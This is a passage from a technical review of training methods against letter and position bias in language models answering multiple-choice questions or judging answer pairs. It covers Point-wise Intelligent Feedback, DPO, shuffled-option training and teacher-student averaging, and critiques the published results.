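|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | own letter | right letter | other letter | other letter |
| Jupiter | absent | right answer | absent | absent |
| Venus | other letter | right letter | own letter | other letter |
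| Saturn | other letter | right letter | other letter | own letter |

Three of the 12 negatives are wrong answers with their own letters, such as "A: Mars". Another three pair wrong content with the right letter, such as "B: Mars". The remaining six pair wrong content with another wrong option's letter, such as "C: Mars".

The three absent strings are "A: Jupiter", "C: Jupiter" and "D: Jupiter". These are the purest binding errors, because only the letter is wrong. Xue and colleagues attribute selection bias to models identifying the right content but outputting a letter they favour, so it is odd that their method leaves out the strings closest to this mistake.

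To save computation, they draw one negative at random for each question. The MMLU training set has 99,842 questions, so one pass should produce about 25,000 wrong answers with their own letters, 25,000 with the correct answer's letter and 50,000 with another wrong letter. Training makes three passes, so it uses at most three of each question's 12 negatives. A question with five options, as in CommonsenseQA, has 20 possible negatives, 12 of which have another wrong letter.

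### The penalty and its ceiling

PIF gives every answer string a fixed target. The right answer should have an average token probability of 1, and a negative instance should not exceed a small value $\lambda$, the ceiling. The average here is a geometric one, which comes from averaging the logarithms:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With $y^+$ for the right answer and $y^-$ for the negative instance, the loss for one question is

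$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIF}} = -\ell(y^+) + \max\big(0,\; \ell(y^-) - \log\lambda\big)$$

The first term is the SCB loss again. The second is the penalty, which is positive only while the negative's average token probability is above the ceiling $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 and that average is 0.10, the penalty is ln 0.10 − ln 0.01 = 2.30. If the average falls to 0.02, the penalty falls to 0.69, and at 0.01 or below it is zero.

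Anyone who implements PIF from the preprint should be careful with the sign. Its separate equation for the negatives has the two terms the other way round, as $\max(0, \log\lambda - \ell(y^-))$. This contradicts the stated aim of pushing negatives below the ceiling, as a comparison shows:

| Average token probability of the negative | Penalty that matches the aim | Penalty with the terms reversed |
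|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.91 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 2.30 |

The reversed version would make unlikely wrong answers more likely and leave likely ones alone. It is probably a misprint, because the preprint's overall formula multiplies by +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, which gives the version in the middle column.

The ceiling is there because a log-probability can fall without limit. A language model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. For a token with probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own score is $1-p$. This derivative shrinks towards zero as training makes a right token more likely, so the training signal fades, but it grows towards 1 as training makes a wrong token less likely. Without a ceiling, the model could keep reducing its loss indefinitely by making an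 already absurd answer even less likely, and this could interfere with learning the right one.

Xue and colleagues tried ceilings of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and kept the one that did best on a validation set of questions held back for such choices. The ceiling can greatly affect the penalty. For a negative with an average token probability of 0.10, the penalty is zero with a ceiling of 0.1 and 6.91 with a ceiling of 0.0001.

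They also found that the starting point matters, and they begin PIF from the weights of a finished RSCB model. The PIF loss omits RSCB's extra term, so the letter has only its ordinary share of the average in this last stage. Any benefit from the extra weight on the letter must therefore come through the starting weights.

### Fixed targets and comparisons

The penalty adapts an earlier method called RRHF (Rank Responses to align language models with Human Feedback). RRHF starts from several responses to one prompt, ranked from best to worst. It scores each response by its average log-probability $\ell$, and for every pair in which the worse response has the higher score, it adds the difference to the loss:

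$$\max\big(0,\; \ell(y_{\text{worse}}) - \ell(y_{\text{better}})\big)$$

PIF replaces the better response's score with the constant $\log\lambda$, so the wrong answer's likelihood has to be below a fixed level rather than below that of another answer. Both methods also train on the best answer in the ordinary way.

This replacement turns pair-wise feedback into point-wise feedback. Pair-wise feedback tells the model only that one answer is better than another, while point-wise feedback scores each answer against a target of its own. The best-known pair-wise method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), whose loss is

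$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{P(y^+\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(y^-\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

$P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls when the probability of the right answer rises relative to that of the wrong one, measured against the frozen copy.

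DPO's loss can improve even when the right answer becomes less likely. Suppose a training step halves the probability of the right answer, from 0.60 to 0.30, and cuts the wrong answer's from 0.01 to 0.0001. The difference inside the square brackets grows by 3.91, so DPO's loss falls. If these are average token probabilities in PIF with a ceiling of 0.01, the wrong answer's penalty is zero before and after the step. The loss on the right answer rises from 0.51 to 1.20, so PIF's total loss rises.

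Xue and colleagues argue that a pair-wise method discards information when absolute targets are available, and PIF did better than DPO in their tests. The argument is sound for multiple-choice questions, where one answer is right and the others are wrong. It would not apply to essays, where people can often say which of two is better but nobody knows what probability either should have. The argument also doesn't rule out using comparisons, since adding the ordinary loss on the right answer to DPO would give that answer an absolute target too.

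### What each wrong answer teaches

Xue and colleagues attribute PIF's effect to the negatives, which they say teach the model both which bindings are incorrect and which contents are wrong. The 12 strings do not contribute equally to these two effects, and some may even lower the probability of the correct letter. The following analysis is an inference from the loss, and Xue and colleagues did not test it.

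A model that already does well on the planet question might give B a probability of 0.85 and each other letter 0.05. After any letter, it might give the planet paired with that letter a probability of 0.98, and it might give Mars 0.01 after a letter that isn't paired with Mars. The table shows the penalty for three negatives at a ceiling of 0.01. The last two columns give the size of the derivative for each token, which is how strongly the penalty pushes that token's score down.

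| Negative instance | Probability of the letter | Probability of "Mars" after it | Penalty | Push on the letter | Push on "Mars" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Mars | 0.05 | 0.98 | 3.10 | 0.475 | 0.010 |
| B: Mars | 0.85 | 0.01 | 2.22 | 0.075 | 0.495 |
| C: Mars | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.475 | 0.495 |

The highest penalty goes to "A: Mars", which is the wrong answer but the only one of the three that correctly binds a letter to its content. The penalty acts mostly on the letter, so it mainly teaches the model that A is wrong here. The ordinary loss on "B: Jupiter" already teaches this, because raising the probability of B lowers the probability of the other letters. The penalty's small effect on "Mars" harms binding, since it makes the model less likely to write "Mars" after the matching letter.

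"B: Mars" is the opposite case. The content is what makes it wrong, and most of the push lands there, so it teaches the model that B does not stand for Mars in this question. This is a genuine lesson in binding, but it has an awkward side effect. The letter B also appears in the right answer, and the two terms of the loss pull it in opposite directions. With $n^+$ and $n^-$ for the number of tokens in the right and wrong strings, the combined loss on the letter is

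$$\left(\frac{1}{n^-} - \frac{1}{n^+}\right)\log p_s$$

When the two strings are equally long, the net push on the right letter is zero, so while the penalty is active, the model gets no direct training on the one token it will have to output. If the wrong string is shorter, training pushes the right letter down. For example, with ten tokens in the right answer and five in the negative, training pushes the right letter down exactly as hard as the ordinary loss alone would push it up. These effects can occur in about a quarter of all draws, since three of the 12 negatives carry the right letter.

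Like half of all negatives, "C: Mars" has both a wrong answer and a wrong binding. It gets the lowest penalty because both errors already make it unlikely under the model. A slightly better model would place it below the ceiling from the start and learn nothing from it.

The more general weakness is that the penalty depends only on an average over the letter and the content, so a model can satisfy it by lowering the probability of the content tokens and leaving the letter's unchanged. Suppose a model wrongly gives A a probability of 0.90 on the planet question. The penalty on "A: Mars" disappears once the probability of "Mars" after A drops to about 0.0001, even if A stays at 0.90. At test time the model outputs only a letter, so it would still answer A.

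This is an extreme case, because the ordinary loss on the right answer also pulls A down. With A at 0.90, the penalty on "A: Mars" pushes the letter's score down with a strength of (1 − 0.90)/2 = 0.05, while the loss on "B: Jupiter" pushes it down with a strength of 0.90/2 = 0.45, nine times as hard. So the penalty is weakest on a wrong letter that the model strongly favours, which is where a remedy for symbol bias should be strongest.

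PIF could still work, because all tokens share the same weights, so training on the contents can also change how the model picks its letter. One could check this by tracking the probabilities of letters and contents separately during training. Xue and colleagues instead measured the finished models' accuracy, $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ and PPA, which cannot show which tokens the penalty acted on.

Adding the absent strings might not solve the problem. In the example, "A: Jupiter" would have the same numbers as "C: Mars", 0.05 for the letter and 0.01 for the planet. The penalty would again be only 0.80, and slightly more than half of the push would be against "Jupiter", the content the model is supposed to choose.

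Longer contents make the imbalance worse. Xue and colleagues suggest using PIF on models that judge pairs of answers, by putting a letter in front of each answer, and Zheng and colleagues (2026) later adapted it to that task for their comparison of debiasing methods. With two options, PIF constructs only two negatives, the worse answer with its own letter and the worse answer with the better answer's letter. If these strings contained a complete chatbot answer, the letter would be one token among hundreds and would barely affect the average.

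## What the tests of point-wise feedback found

Xue and colleagues compared PIF with the three simpler methods on LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They trained each model on either MMLU or the smaller CommonsenseQA, which has 8,971 training questions. The test sets had 14,042 questions for MMLU and 1,221 for CommonsenseQA. In the table, "symbol only" is the version trained on letters alone, and "lowest accuracy" is the worst result in the answer-moving test.

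| Model and training | MMLU, $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ | MMLU, PPA | MMLU, accuracy | MMLU, lowest accuracy | CommonsenseQA, $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ | CommonsenseQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, symbol only | 7.7 | 78.9 | 54.6 | 45.6 | 1.3 | 79.8 |
| 7B, SCB | 4.7 | 80.5 | 53.8 | 47.7 | 2.0 | 78.4 |
| 7B, RSCB | 3.0 | 79.8 | 54.4 | 49.0 | 2.4 | 79.7 |
| 7B, PIF | 2.7 | 80.8 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 1.3 | 79.4 |
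| 13B, symbol only | 3.8 | 80.5 | 59.2 | 54.8 | 2.8 | 81.5 |
| 13B, SCB | 5.6 | 79.8 | 58.6 | 50.2 | 2.6 | 81.0 |
| 13B, RSCB | 3.1 | 80.9 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 1.9 | 80.9 |
| 13B, PIF | 3.0 | 81.0 | 60.0 | 56.8 | 0.9 | 82.2 |

Compared with symbol-only training, PIF cut the bias on MMLU by about two thirds in the smaller model and by a fifth in the larger one. On CommonsenseQA, it cut the larger model's bias from 2.8 to 0.9, while the smaller model's bias was reported as 1.3 with both methods. Both of those values should be slightly higher, since the accuracies they summarise give 1.4 for symbol-only training and 1.6 for PIF.

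The models' answers became only slightly more stable. The 7B model's PPA rose from 78.9% to 80.8%, which is half an order out of 24, and the 13B model's rose by a quarter as much. This weakens the claim that PIF works by improving symbol binding, because Xue and colleagues chose PPA as their measure of binding. In the 7B model, the share of orders in which the model chose content other than its most frequent choice fell by less than a tenth, while $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ fell by two thirds. As with SCB, most of the improvement must have come from spreading the unstable answers more evenly over the letters.

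Xue and colleagues also claim a "substantial enhancement" in accuracy in their abstract. The gains over symbol-only training on MMLU were 0.4 points for the 7B model and 0.8 for the 13B model. They report no repeated runs or error bars. With 14,042 questions, the difference between two independent accuracies has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The standard error here is probably smaller, because the two models being compared answer the same questions, but it doesn't include the randomness of training, which only repeated runs could measure. The 13B model's starting accuracy is also doubtful. Its accuracies on the four subject groups, weighted by group size, average 58.6% rather than the printed 59.2%, which would make the gain about 1.5 points.

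CommonsenseQA has too few questions to test differences of this size. Even a model with no letter preference would have a nonzero $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ there. If moving the right answers changes whether such a model is correct on 8% of the questions, chance alone produces a $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ of about 0.65, not far below the 0.9 of the 13B model after PIF.

### The swings that remain

The average can be low even when accuracy changes a lot at individual letters. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in points, when every right answer moves to one letter.

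| Model, training and test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, symbol only, MMLU | +11.1 | −9.0 | +3.8 | −6.8 |
| 7B, PIF, MMLU | −5.5 | −0.1 | −2.0 | +3.4 |
| 7B, PIF, Humanities | −10.7 | −0.1 | −1.6 | +3.6 |
| 13B, symbol only, MMLU | −4.4 | +5.4 | −2.9 | +2.3 |
| 13B, PIF, MMLU | −2.6 | −1.3 | +4.8 | −3.2 |
| 13B, PIF, STEM | −0.5 | −2.3 | +10.8 | −5.6 |

After PIF, both models had weaker preferences, but for different letters than before. The 7B model had favoured A and now avoided it. On Humanities questions, its accuracy fell from 53.1% to 42.4% when the right answers were all at A, slightly below the symbol-only model's worst result on those questions (43.3%). The 13B model gained 10.8 points on STEM questions when the right answers were all moved to C. After symbol-only training, its largest STEM swing was 10.5 points, with the right answers at B.

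### How much the negatives contributed

Most of the improvement came before training on negative instances. RSCB lowered the 7B model's $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ on MMLU from 7.7 to 3.0, and PIF then lowered it to 2.7. For the 13B model, PIF lowered it only from 3.1 to 3.0. PIF reduced the 13B model's bias on Humanities from 6.8 to 2.9 but increased it in the other three subject groups, for example from 2.8 to 4.8 on STEM.

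The accuracy results are better evidence for including the negative examples. On MMLU, SCB and RSCB did not improve accuracy, but moving from RSCB to PIF raised it by 0.6 points in the 7B model and 1.3 in the 13B model. This fits Xue and colleagues' view that the negative examples also teach the model which option contents are wrong.

Extra training could also explain part of this. PIF starts from a finished RSCB model, so if each stage used the three passes that Xue and colleagues list, the PIF models were trained on the right answers six times and the others three times. A fair control would train the RSCB model for three more passes without negatives, but Xue and colleagues did not run one. More training weakened letter preferences in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, but that training used additional examples rather than more passes over the same ones.

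Xue and colleagues also ran PIF directly on the original LLaMA2 models, though they used the results only to choose PIF's starting weights. These runs allow a cleaner comparison with SCB, which starts from the same models and uses the same loss without PIF's penalty on negatives. The first two rows below therefore differ only in the penalty and possibly the learning rate, which Xue and colleagues tuned on validation questions.

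| Training on MMLU | 7B, $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ | 7B, PPA | 7B, accuracy | 13B, $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ | 13B, PPA | 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCB from the original model | 4.7 | 80.5 | 53.8 | 5.6 | 79.8 | 58.6 |
| PIF from the original model | 7.9 | 73.5 | 52.8 | 3.6 | 80.1 | 58.7 |
| PIF from symbol only | 3.7 | 79.6 | 54.8 | 6.5 | 80.4 | 57.8 |
| PIF from SCB | 4.4 | 78.3 | 52.2 | 3.2 | 81.0 | 59.5 |
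| PIF from RSCB | 2.7 | 80.8 | 55.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 | 60.0 |

In the 7B model, adding the penalty made all three measures worse. The bias rose from 4.7 to 7.9, no better than with symbol-only training, and PPA dropped by 7 points. In the 13B model, the penalty reduced the bias by 2 points and barely changed the other two measures. The results may differ because the smaller model first has to learn to answer lettered questions at all, which the penalty makes harder. But with one run per model, the difference could also be due to chance.

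The 6.5 in the third row must be a misprint. The same model's values for the four subject groups lie between 3.2 and 4.9, and the overall $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ cannot exceed the highest of them.

### Shuffling as a rival to negatives

Xue and colleagues also tried ordinary data augmentation on the 7B model, adding a copy of each question with its options shuffled. This takes about as much compute as adding one negative. On MMLU, it gave a $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ of 2.7, the same as PIF's. Shuffling did better on STEM (2.0 against 3.7) and worse on Humanities (5.9 against 3.9).

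PIF was more accurate, at 55.0% against 54.3%. Nearly all of this lead came from Humanities, where PIF was 2 points ahead, while the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other on STEM and social science. Xue and colleagues conclude that augmentation is no better than PIF. But PIF, the more complicated method, reduced the bias no further than shuffling did. The researchers do not say which weights the augmented model started from. If it started from the original LLaMA2, PIF had the advantage of an extra training stage.

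A more thorough version of shuffling, called Perm, trains on every possible order of a question's options. To keep the amount of training the same, they used only one in 24 of the MMLU questions (about 4,160) and one in 120 of the CommonsenseQA questions (about 75). A chart without printed values shows a clear reduction in bias. They do not report accuracy, which could well have suffered because training used far fewer different questions.

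The version of Perm that Xue and colleagues tested had no more training examples than the ordinary set, so the computation it needs is no reason to prefer PIF. They dismiss Perm as impractical because using all orders of all questions would take too much computation, but that is true only of the full version, which would make the MMLU training set 24 times as large.

### Why DPO did worse

Xue and colleagues also used their constructed negatives with DPO to compare point-wise with pair-wise feedback. With DPO, $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ on MMLU was 5.0 for the 7B model and 4.9 for the 13B model, compared with 2.7 and 3.0 for PIF. DPO's PPA was about 3 points lower than PIF's in both models. In the 13B model, DPO was worse than symbol-only training on bias, PPA and accuracy. The paper doesn't give DPO's settings or starting weights, so bad tuning is one possible explanation for its weaker results.

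Another is likelihood displacement, where DPO's loss improves even though the preferred answer becomes less likely, as in the earlier example. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this can happen even with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and much of the lost probability went to variants of "Yes". Their analysis links the effect to preferred and rejected answers having similar internal representations.

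PIF's negatives are often very similar to the right answer. Take the right answer "B: Jupiter" and the negative "B: Mars", and ignore the colon. The probability of the letter appears in both terms of DPO's difference and cancels:

$$\log P(\text{B, Jupiter}) - \log P(\text{B, Mars}) = \log P(\text{Jupiter}\mid\text{B}) - \log P(\text{Mars}\mid\text{B})$$

DPO's loss therefore doesn't depend on the probability of B on this pair, although B is the token the model must output at test time. The same is true for the quarter of negatives that carry the right letter. PIF includes the ordinary loss on the right answer, which DPO lacks, and this loss can raise the probability of B again once the negative is below the ceiling.

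Nobody has tested whether displacement explains DPO's result here. It could do so only if the lost probability went to a wrong letter, because lowering the probabilities of all four letters equally would not change the model's choice among them. Razin and colleagues also find that adding the ordinary loss on the preferred answer reduces displacement, though removing pairs of similar answers worked better in their experiments on refusing unsafe requests. PIF's advantage may therefore come from its loss on the right answer rather than from point-wise feedback itself.

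### The 2026 re-test

The only published re-test of PIF seems to be by Zheng and colleagues (2026), who used it as a baseline for their own reinforcement learning method, PA-GRPO. They wrote their own implementation of PIF, but they gave it the same training budget as the other trained methods and averaged the results over three runs. They did not report how much the results varied between runs.

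The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on MMLU questions for the multiple-choice tests, and on pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena for the judging tests. They kept only training items on which the Llama model changed its answer when the options were reordered. Each cell in the table gives the value before and then after PIF, in percent. The first four tests are judging tests with two options, and the other three are multiple-choice tests with four. The multiple-choice tests include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and TinyMMLU, a 100-question extract of MMLU.

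| Test | Llama-8B, accuracy | Llama-8B, consistency | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, consistency | Qwen3-32B, accuracy | Qwen3-32B, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 59.6 → 76.1 | 25.2 → 84.6 | 71.2 → 75.1 | 56.3 → 83.2 | 78.5 → 79.4 | 83.4 → 86.5 |
| JudgeBench | 35.0 → 53.3 | 34.8 → 59.2 | 43.9 → 54.3 | 45.5 → 59.6 | 55.4 → 62.2 | 62.1 → 68.4 |
| PreferenceBench | 60.8 → 54.3 | 22.6 → 37.1 | 82.3 → 77.7 | 70.2 → 64.2 | 84.9 → 89.3 | 85.1 → 90.6 |
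| RewardBench | 60.5 → 73.7 | 31.5 → 76.7 | 79.3 → 83.9 | 73.8 → 80.1 | 85.4 → 90.8 | 84.3 → 90.9 |
| GPQA | 27.3 → 29.1 | 40.0 → 49.7 | 32.5 → 32.7 | 48.2 → 68.7 | 40.4 → 52.1 | 59.9 → 72.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 73.0 → 73.3 | 82.5 → 83.0 | 90.5 → 92.2 | 94.7 → 95.4 | 94.5 → 96.1 | 97.2 → 97.6 |
| TinyMMLU | 54.2 → 56.9 | 68.9 → 69.1 | 67.4 → 75.1 | 79.6 → 81.4 | 76.5 → 84.3 | 86.0 → 92.0 |

Consistency rose in 20 of the 21 comparisons and accuracy in 19, which is a good result for a baseline in a rival's paper. The largest gain in consistency was for the Llama model on MT-Bench.

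PIF's clear failure was on PreferenceBench, where it lowered the accuracy of both 8-billion-parameter models, and the Llama model still changed its verdict on most pairs. The training data alone can't explain the failure, since standard reinforcement learning on the same data brought the Llama model to 85.1% consistency.

On the multiple-choice tests, which are closest to what Xue and colleagues designed PIF for, the Llama model improved little. Its consistency barely changed on ARC-Challenge and TinyMMLU. It rose by almost 10 points on GPQA, but accuracy there was still only 29.1%, not much better than guessing. Zheng and colleagues also measured how far this model's accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. On TinyMMLU, the standard deviation fell from 3.3 points to 1.8 while consistency hardly changed, much as in the 2024 experiments. On GPQA, the standard deviation rose slightly,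 from 5.6 to 6.3, even though consistency improved.

Reasoning step by step before answering made the same model more consistent than PIF did on all three tests. Without any training, it reached a consistency of 84.2% on ARC-Challenge, 74.3% on TinyMMLU and 53.9% on GPQA. The untrained models in the table answered directly. Zheng and colleagues do not specify whether the PIF models did too, so some of PIF's gains could reflect a different way of answering.

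Some of the printed figures also contradict each other. For Qwen3-32B with PIF on JudgeBench, consistent accuracy is 36.9% and consistency is 68.4%. Accuracy can be at most 52.7% by the rule for pairs given earlier, but the printed value is 62.2%. The untrained model's figures on that test have the same problem.

The re-test doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives either. Zheng and colleagues compared PIF with untrained models and other debiasing methods, but not with ordinary fine-tuning on the same right answers, the 2024 baseline. They also don't mention an RSCB stage in their description of PIF. If they skipped that stage, they may have tested a weaker version of the method, because the starting weights made a large difference to LLaMA2-7B's results.

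## Training on reordered copies of the same question

The simplest way to train against selection bias is to use shuffled copies of the training questions. A program reorders the answer contents under the fixed letters A to D and changes the target to the letter now in front of the correct answer. If Jupiter moves from B to D in the planet question, the target becomes D. Xue and colleagues used such copies as a control and found that they reduced LLaMA2-7B's bias on MMLU as much as PIF did, with about the same resources.

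Over all 24 orders of that question, each letter is the target six times. Suppose a model ignores the contents and always gives letter $k$ the probability $q_k$. Its average loss over the 24 copies is

$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\ln q_k$$

The average loss is lowest, at ln 4 or 1.386, when every letter has a probability of 25%. Any fixed preference for one letter raises it. For example, if the model gives A 40% and the other letters 20% each, the loss is 1.436.

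A dataset with right answers spread evenly over the letters has the same effect without copies. Reordered copies also work against shortcuts tied to single questions. A model that sees the planet question three times in the same order can lower its loss by memorising that the answer is B. If the order changes each time, only learning to link the question with Jupiter helps. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several right answers, suggests that models pick up positional habits from training data with fixed orders, because three models did worse once the options were shuffled. It leaves open whether training on random orders would help.

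Training on reordered copies removes the reward for preferring a particular letter, but the preference may remain. If a model assigns 99% probability to the right letter in every order, a slight preference for A adds almost nothing to its training loss. The same preference could still decide the answer to a harder question where two options are nearly tied.

### Twenty-four orders or four

Training on every order takes $K!$ copies of a question with $K$ options, or 24 copies for four options and 120 for five. The MMLU training set would grow to about 2.4 million examples.

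Cyclic shifts need only $K$ copies. The program moves every content up one line and puts the first one at the bottom, repeating this until each content has appeared next to each letter once. With four options, this balances the letters as well as using all 24 orders does, with a sixth as many copies. But the contents mostly stay in the same sequence. If the original list is Mars, Jupiter, Venus, Saturn, then Jupiter comes directly after Mars in three of the four shifts, compared with six of the 24 possible orders. If Jupiter is the correct answer, a model could learn to pick whatever follows Mars and be right most of the time.

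It is unclear whether this matters in training. *Hearing the Order* (2025) found that language models with audio input did better when the final answer was chosen by a vote over all orders than by a vote over cyclic shifts alone, but the voting took place at answering time.

Drawing a new random order for the options each time a question comes up takes even less compute. Training takes no more steps than usual, and three passes over the data give each question up to three different orders.

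### Testing against the worst order

Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, tested training on all orders with a demanding measure. Their program goes through the orders of a question until the model gets one wrong, and counts the question as correct only if it never does. With $z_\sigma(q)$ for the content chosen in order $\sigma$, $c$ for the right one and $N$ questions, worst-order accuracy is

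$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\min_{\sigma}\mathbf{1}[z_\sigma(q)=c]$$

A question that the model gets right in 23 of 24 orders counts as about 0.96 of a correct answer in average accuracy and as zero in worst-order accuracy. A model with 95% accuracy in each order would have a worst-order accuracy of 29% if its errors were independent across orders, and 95% if they all fell on the same questions. With two options, worst-order accuracy is the same as consistent accuracy.

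Average accuracy can hide these errors because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) reshuffled the options of medical questions once, found that average accuracy changed by less than one point in every comparison, and concluded that answer position hardly matters. The models could still have changed their answers to many questions.

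Without fine-tuning, LLaMA2-7B scored 40.9% on MMLU in the original order and 6.2% in the worst case, where a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in all 24 orders of the options. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 64.8% to 40.4%. Even 6.2% is far above what random guessing would give, because a model that guessed would almost never be right 24 times in a row. Zong and colleagues stress that many models fall "below chance", but they compare with 25%, the accuracy of a single guess.

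The test also detects more than a preference for a particular letter. LLaMA2-7B answered 27.3% of the questions correctly in all four cyclic shifts, but only 6.2% in all 24 orders. Some of this drop is inevitable, because more orders give the model more chances to fail. PriDe, which corrects for a fixed preference among the letters, raised the model's worst-order accuracy only from 6.2% to 6.4%.

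Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B with LoRA for one pass over the training questions of ARC-Challenge or MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. They trained one version on each question with its options in the original order and another on each question with its options in every order. The "kept" columns give the share of questions answered correctly in the original order that the model also got right in every other order.

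| Training | ARC, original order | ARC, worst order | ARC, kept | MedMCQA, original order | MedMCQA, worst order | MedMCQA, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 8.0% | 17% | 38.0% | 1.6% | 4% |
| Original order only | 51.4% | 15.0% | 29% | 45.0% | 14.4% | 32% |
| All orders | 67.6% | 47.7% | 71% | 46.8% | 26.1% | 56% |

Training on all orders tripled worst-order accuracy on ARC-Challenge compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and nearly doubled it on MedMCQA. But one pass over all orders contains up to 24 times as many examples, and Zong and colleagues don't report a model trained on the original order alone for as many examples. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy in the original order also rose by 16 points, so the gain may have come from more training rather than from reordering. The MedMCQA result is better evidence that reordering itself helps, since accuracy in the original order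 rose by less than two points while worst-order accuracy rose by almost 12.

Even after this training, the model gave a wrong answer in at least one order on 29% of the ARC questions and 44% of the MedMCQA questions that it had originally got right, so Zong and colleagues claim only that the training eases the problem. Their starting model was also unusually biased by today's standards. In their answer-moving test on MMLU, LLaMA2-7B had a gap of 29 points between its best and worst letters, whereas Li and colleagues measured a gap of 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B when it answered directly.

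### Shuffling with equal training

Two experiments from 2026 separate the effect of new orders from that of more training. *Maya a1* (2026) fine-tuned a model that chooses among given options without generating text token by token. It used 2,818 training examples and shuffled the options in each one at random on every pass. The flip rate fell from 25.8% to 7.2%. Training on the same examples without shuffling lowered it to 11.4%. Shuffling accounts for 4.2 points of the improvement (confidence interval 2.2 to 6.4), and ordinary fine-tuning for the other 14.4. *Maya a1* suggests that ordinary fine-tuning may have helped so much because it taught the model to use the options' contents at all.

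In *DashArena*, Wang and Deng (2026) found a larger effect in a judge that compares two data dashboards. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that also reads images, on 255 pairs labelled by Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one version for two passes on every pair in both orders, reversing the label in the swapped copy. They trained the other for four passes on the pairs in one order, so both versions were trained on 1,020 examples in total. On 99 test pairs, consistency was 93.9% with swapped copies and 83.8% without. The test was small, so the confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 1.0 to 19.2 points. The judge trained without swaps favoured the second dashboard, picking the first 42.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% after training with swaps.

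Training on swapped copies made the judge's verdicts more consistent, but agreement with human judges rose by only one point. Swapping also improved consistency more than extra data did. A judge trained on 64 pairs in both orders was more consistent (91.9%) than the judge trained on 255 pairs in one order.

Random reordering may still leave some bias if the list is long. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) studied models that sort a list of search results by relevance. Without reordered training data, performance fell sharply when the relevant document was near the end of the list. Random reordering reduced the drop but did not remove it, and the paper recommends deliberately spreading the training examples evenly over the positions. With four options and many questions, random reordering already comes close to an even spread.

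### Learning from an averaged teacher

Reordered copies with hard labels require an answer key. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, replaced the key with a model's own predictions, averaged over the orders. A large model, the teacher, answers each training question in every order, and a second model, the student, learns to give the average in a single pass. With $P(a \mid x, \sigma)$ for the probability that the teacher gives content $a$ in order $\sigma$, the average is

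$$\bar{P}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\sigma} P(a \mid x, \sigma)$$

The student's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \bar{P}(a \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\bar{P}(a \mid x)}{P_\theta(a \mid x, \sigma)}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the student's prediction, and training averages the loss over questions and orders. The student receives one order at a time, but its target for each option's content is the same in every order.

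Suppose the teacher compares two summaries, X and Y. With X first, it gives the letter A a probability of 0.90. With Y first, it gives A 0.60, so X gets 0.40. The teacher picks A both times, which means its choice changes from X to Y when the order is reversed.

| | X first | Y first |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability for X | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Student's target for X | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Student's target for the letter A | 0.65 | 0.35 |
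| Loss if the student copies the teacher | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The loss is zero only if the student gives X a probability of 0.65 in both orders. The student would then choose X consistently, whether or not X is the better summary. If the teacher's average favours the wrong option, the student learns to choose that option in every order.

How much averaging helps depends mainly on how biased the teacher was. Averaging raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama2-chat from 61.2% to 68.3% on RACE++, a set of English reading questions for Chinese students. For FlanT5-3B, which was already fairly stable, accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.3%. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found a similar pattern with judges that pick a score from a list. Averaging over balanced orders detectably improved agreement with people in eight of 12 comparisons, and these involved the most biased judges.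 But when Zong and colleagues combined LLaMA2-7B's answers across all orders by vote, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.9% to 33.6%. This may be partly because a vote ignores how confident the model was in each order.

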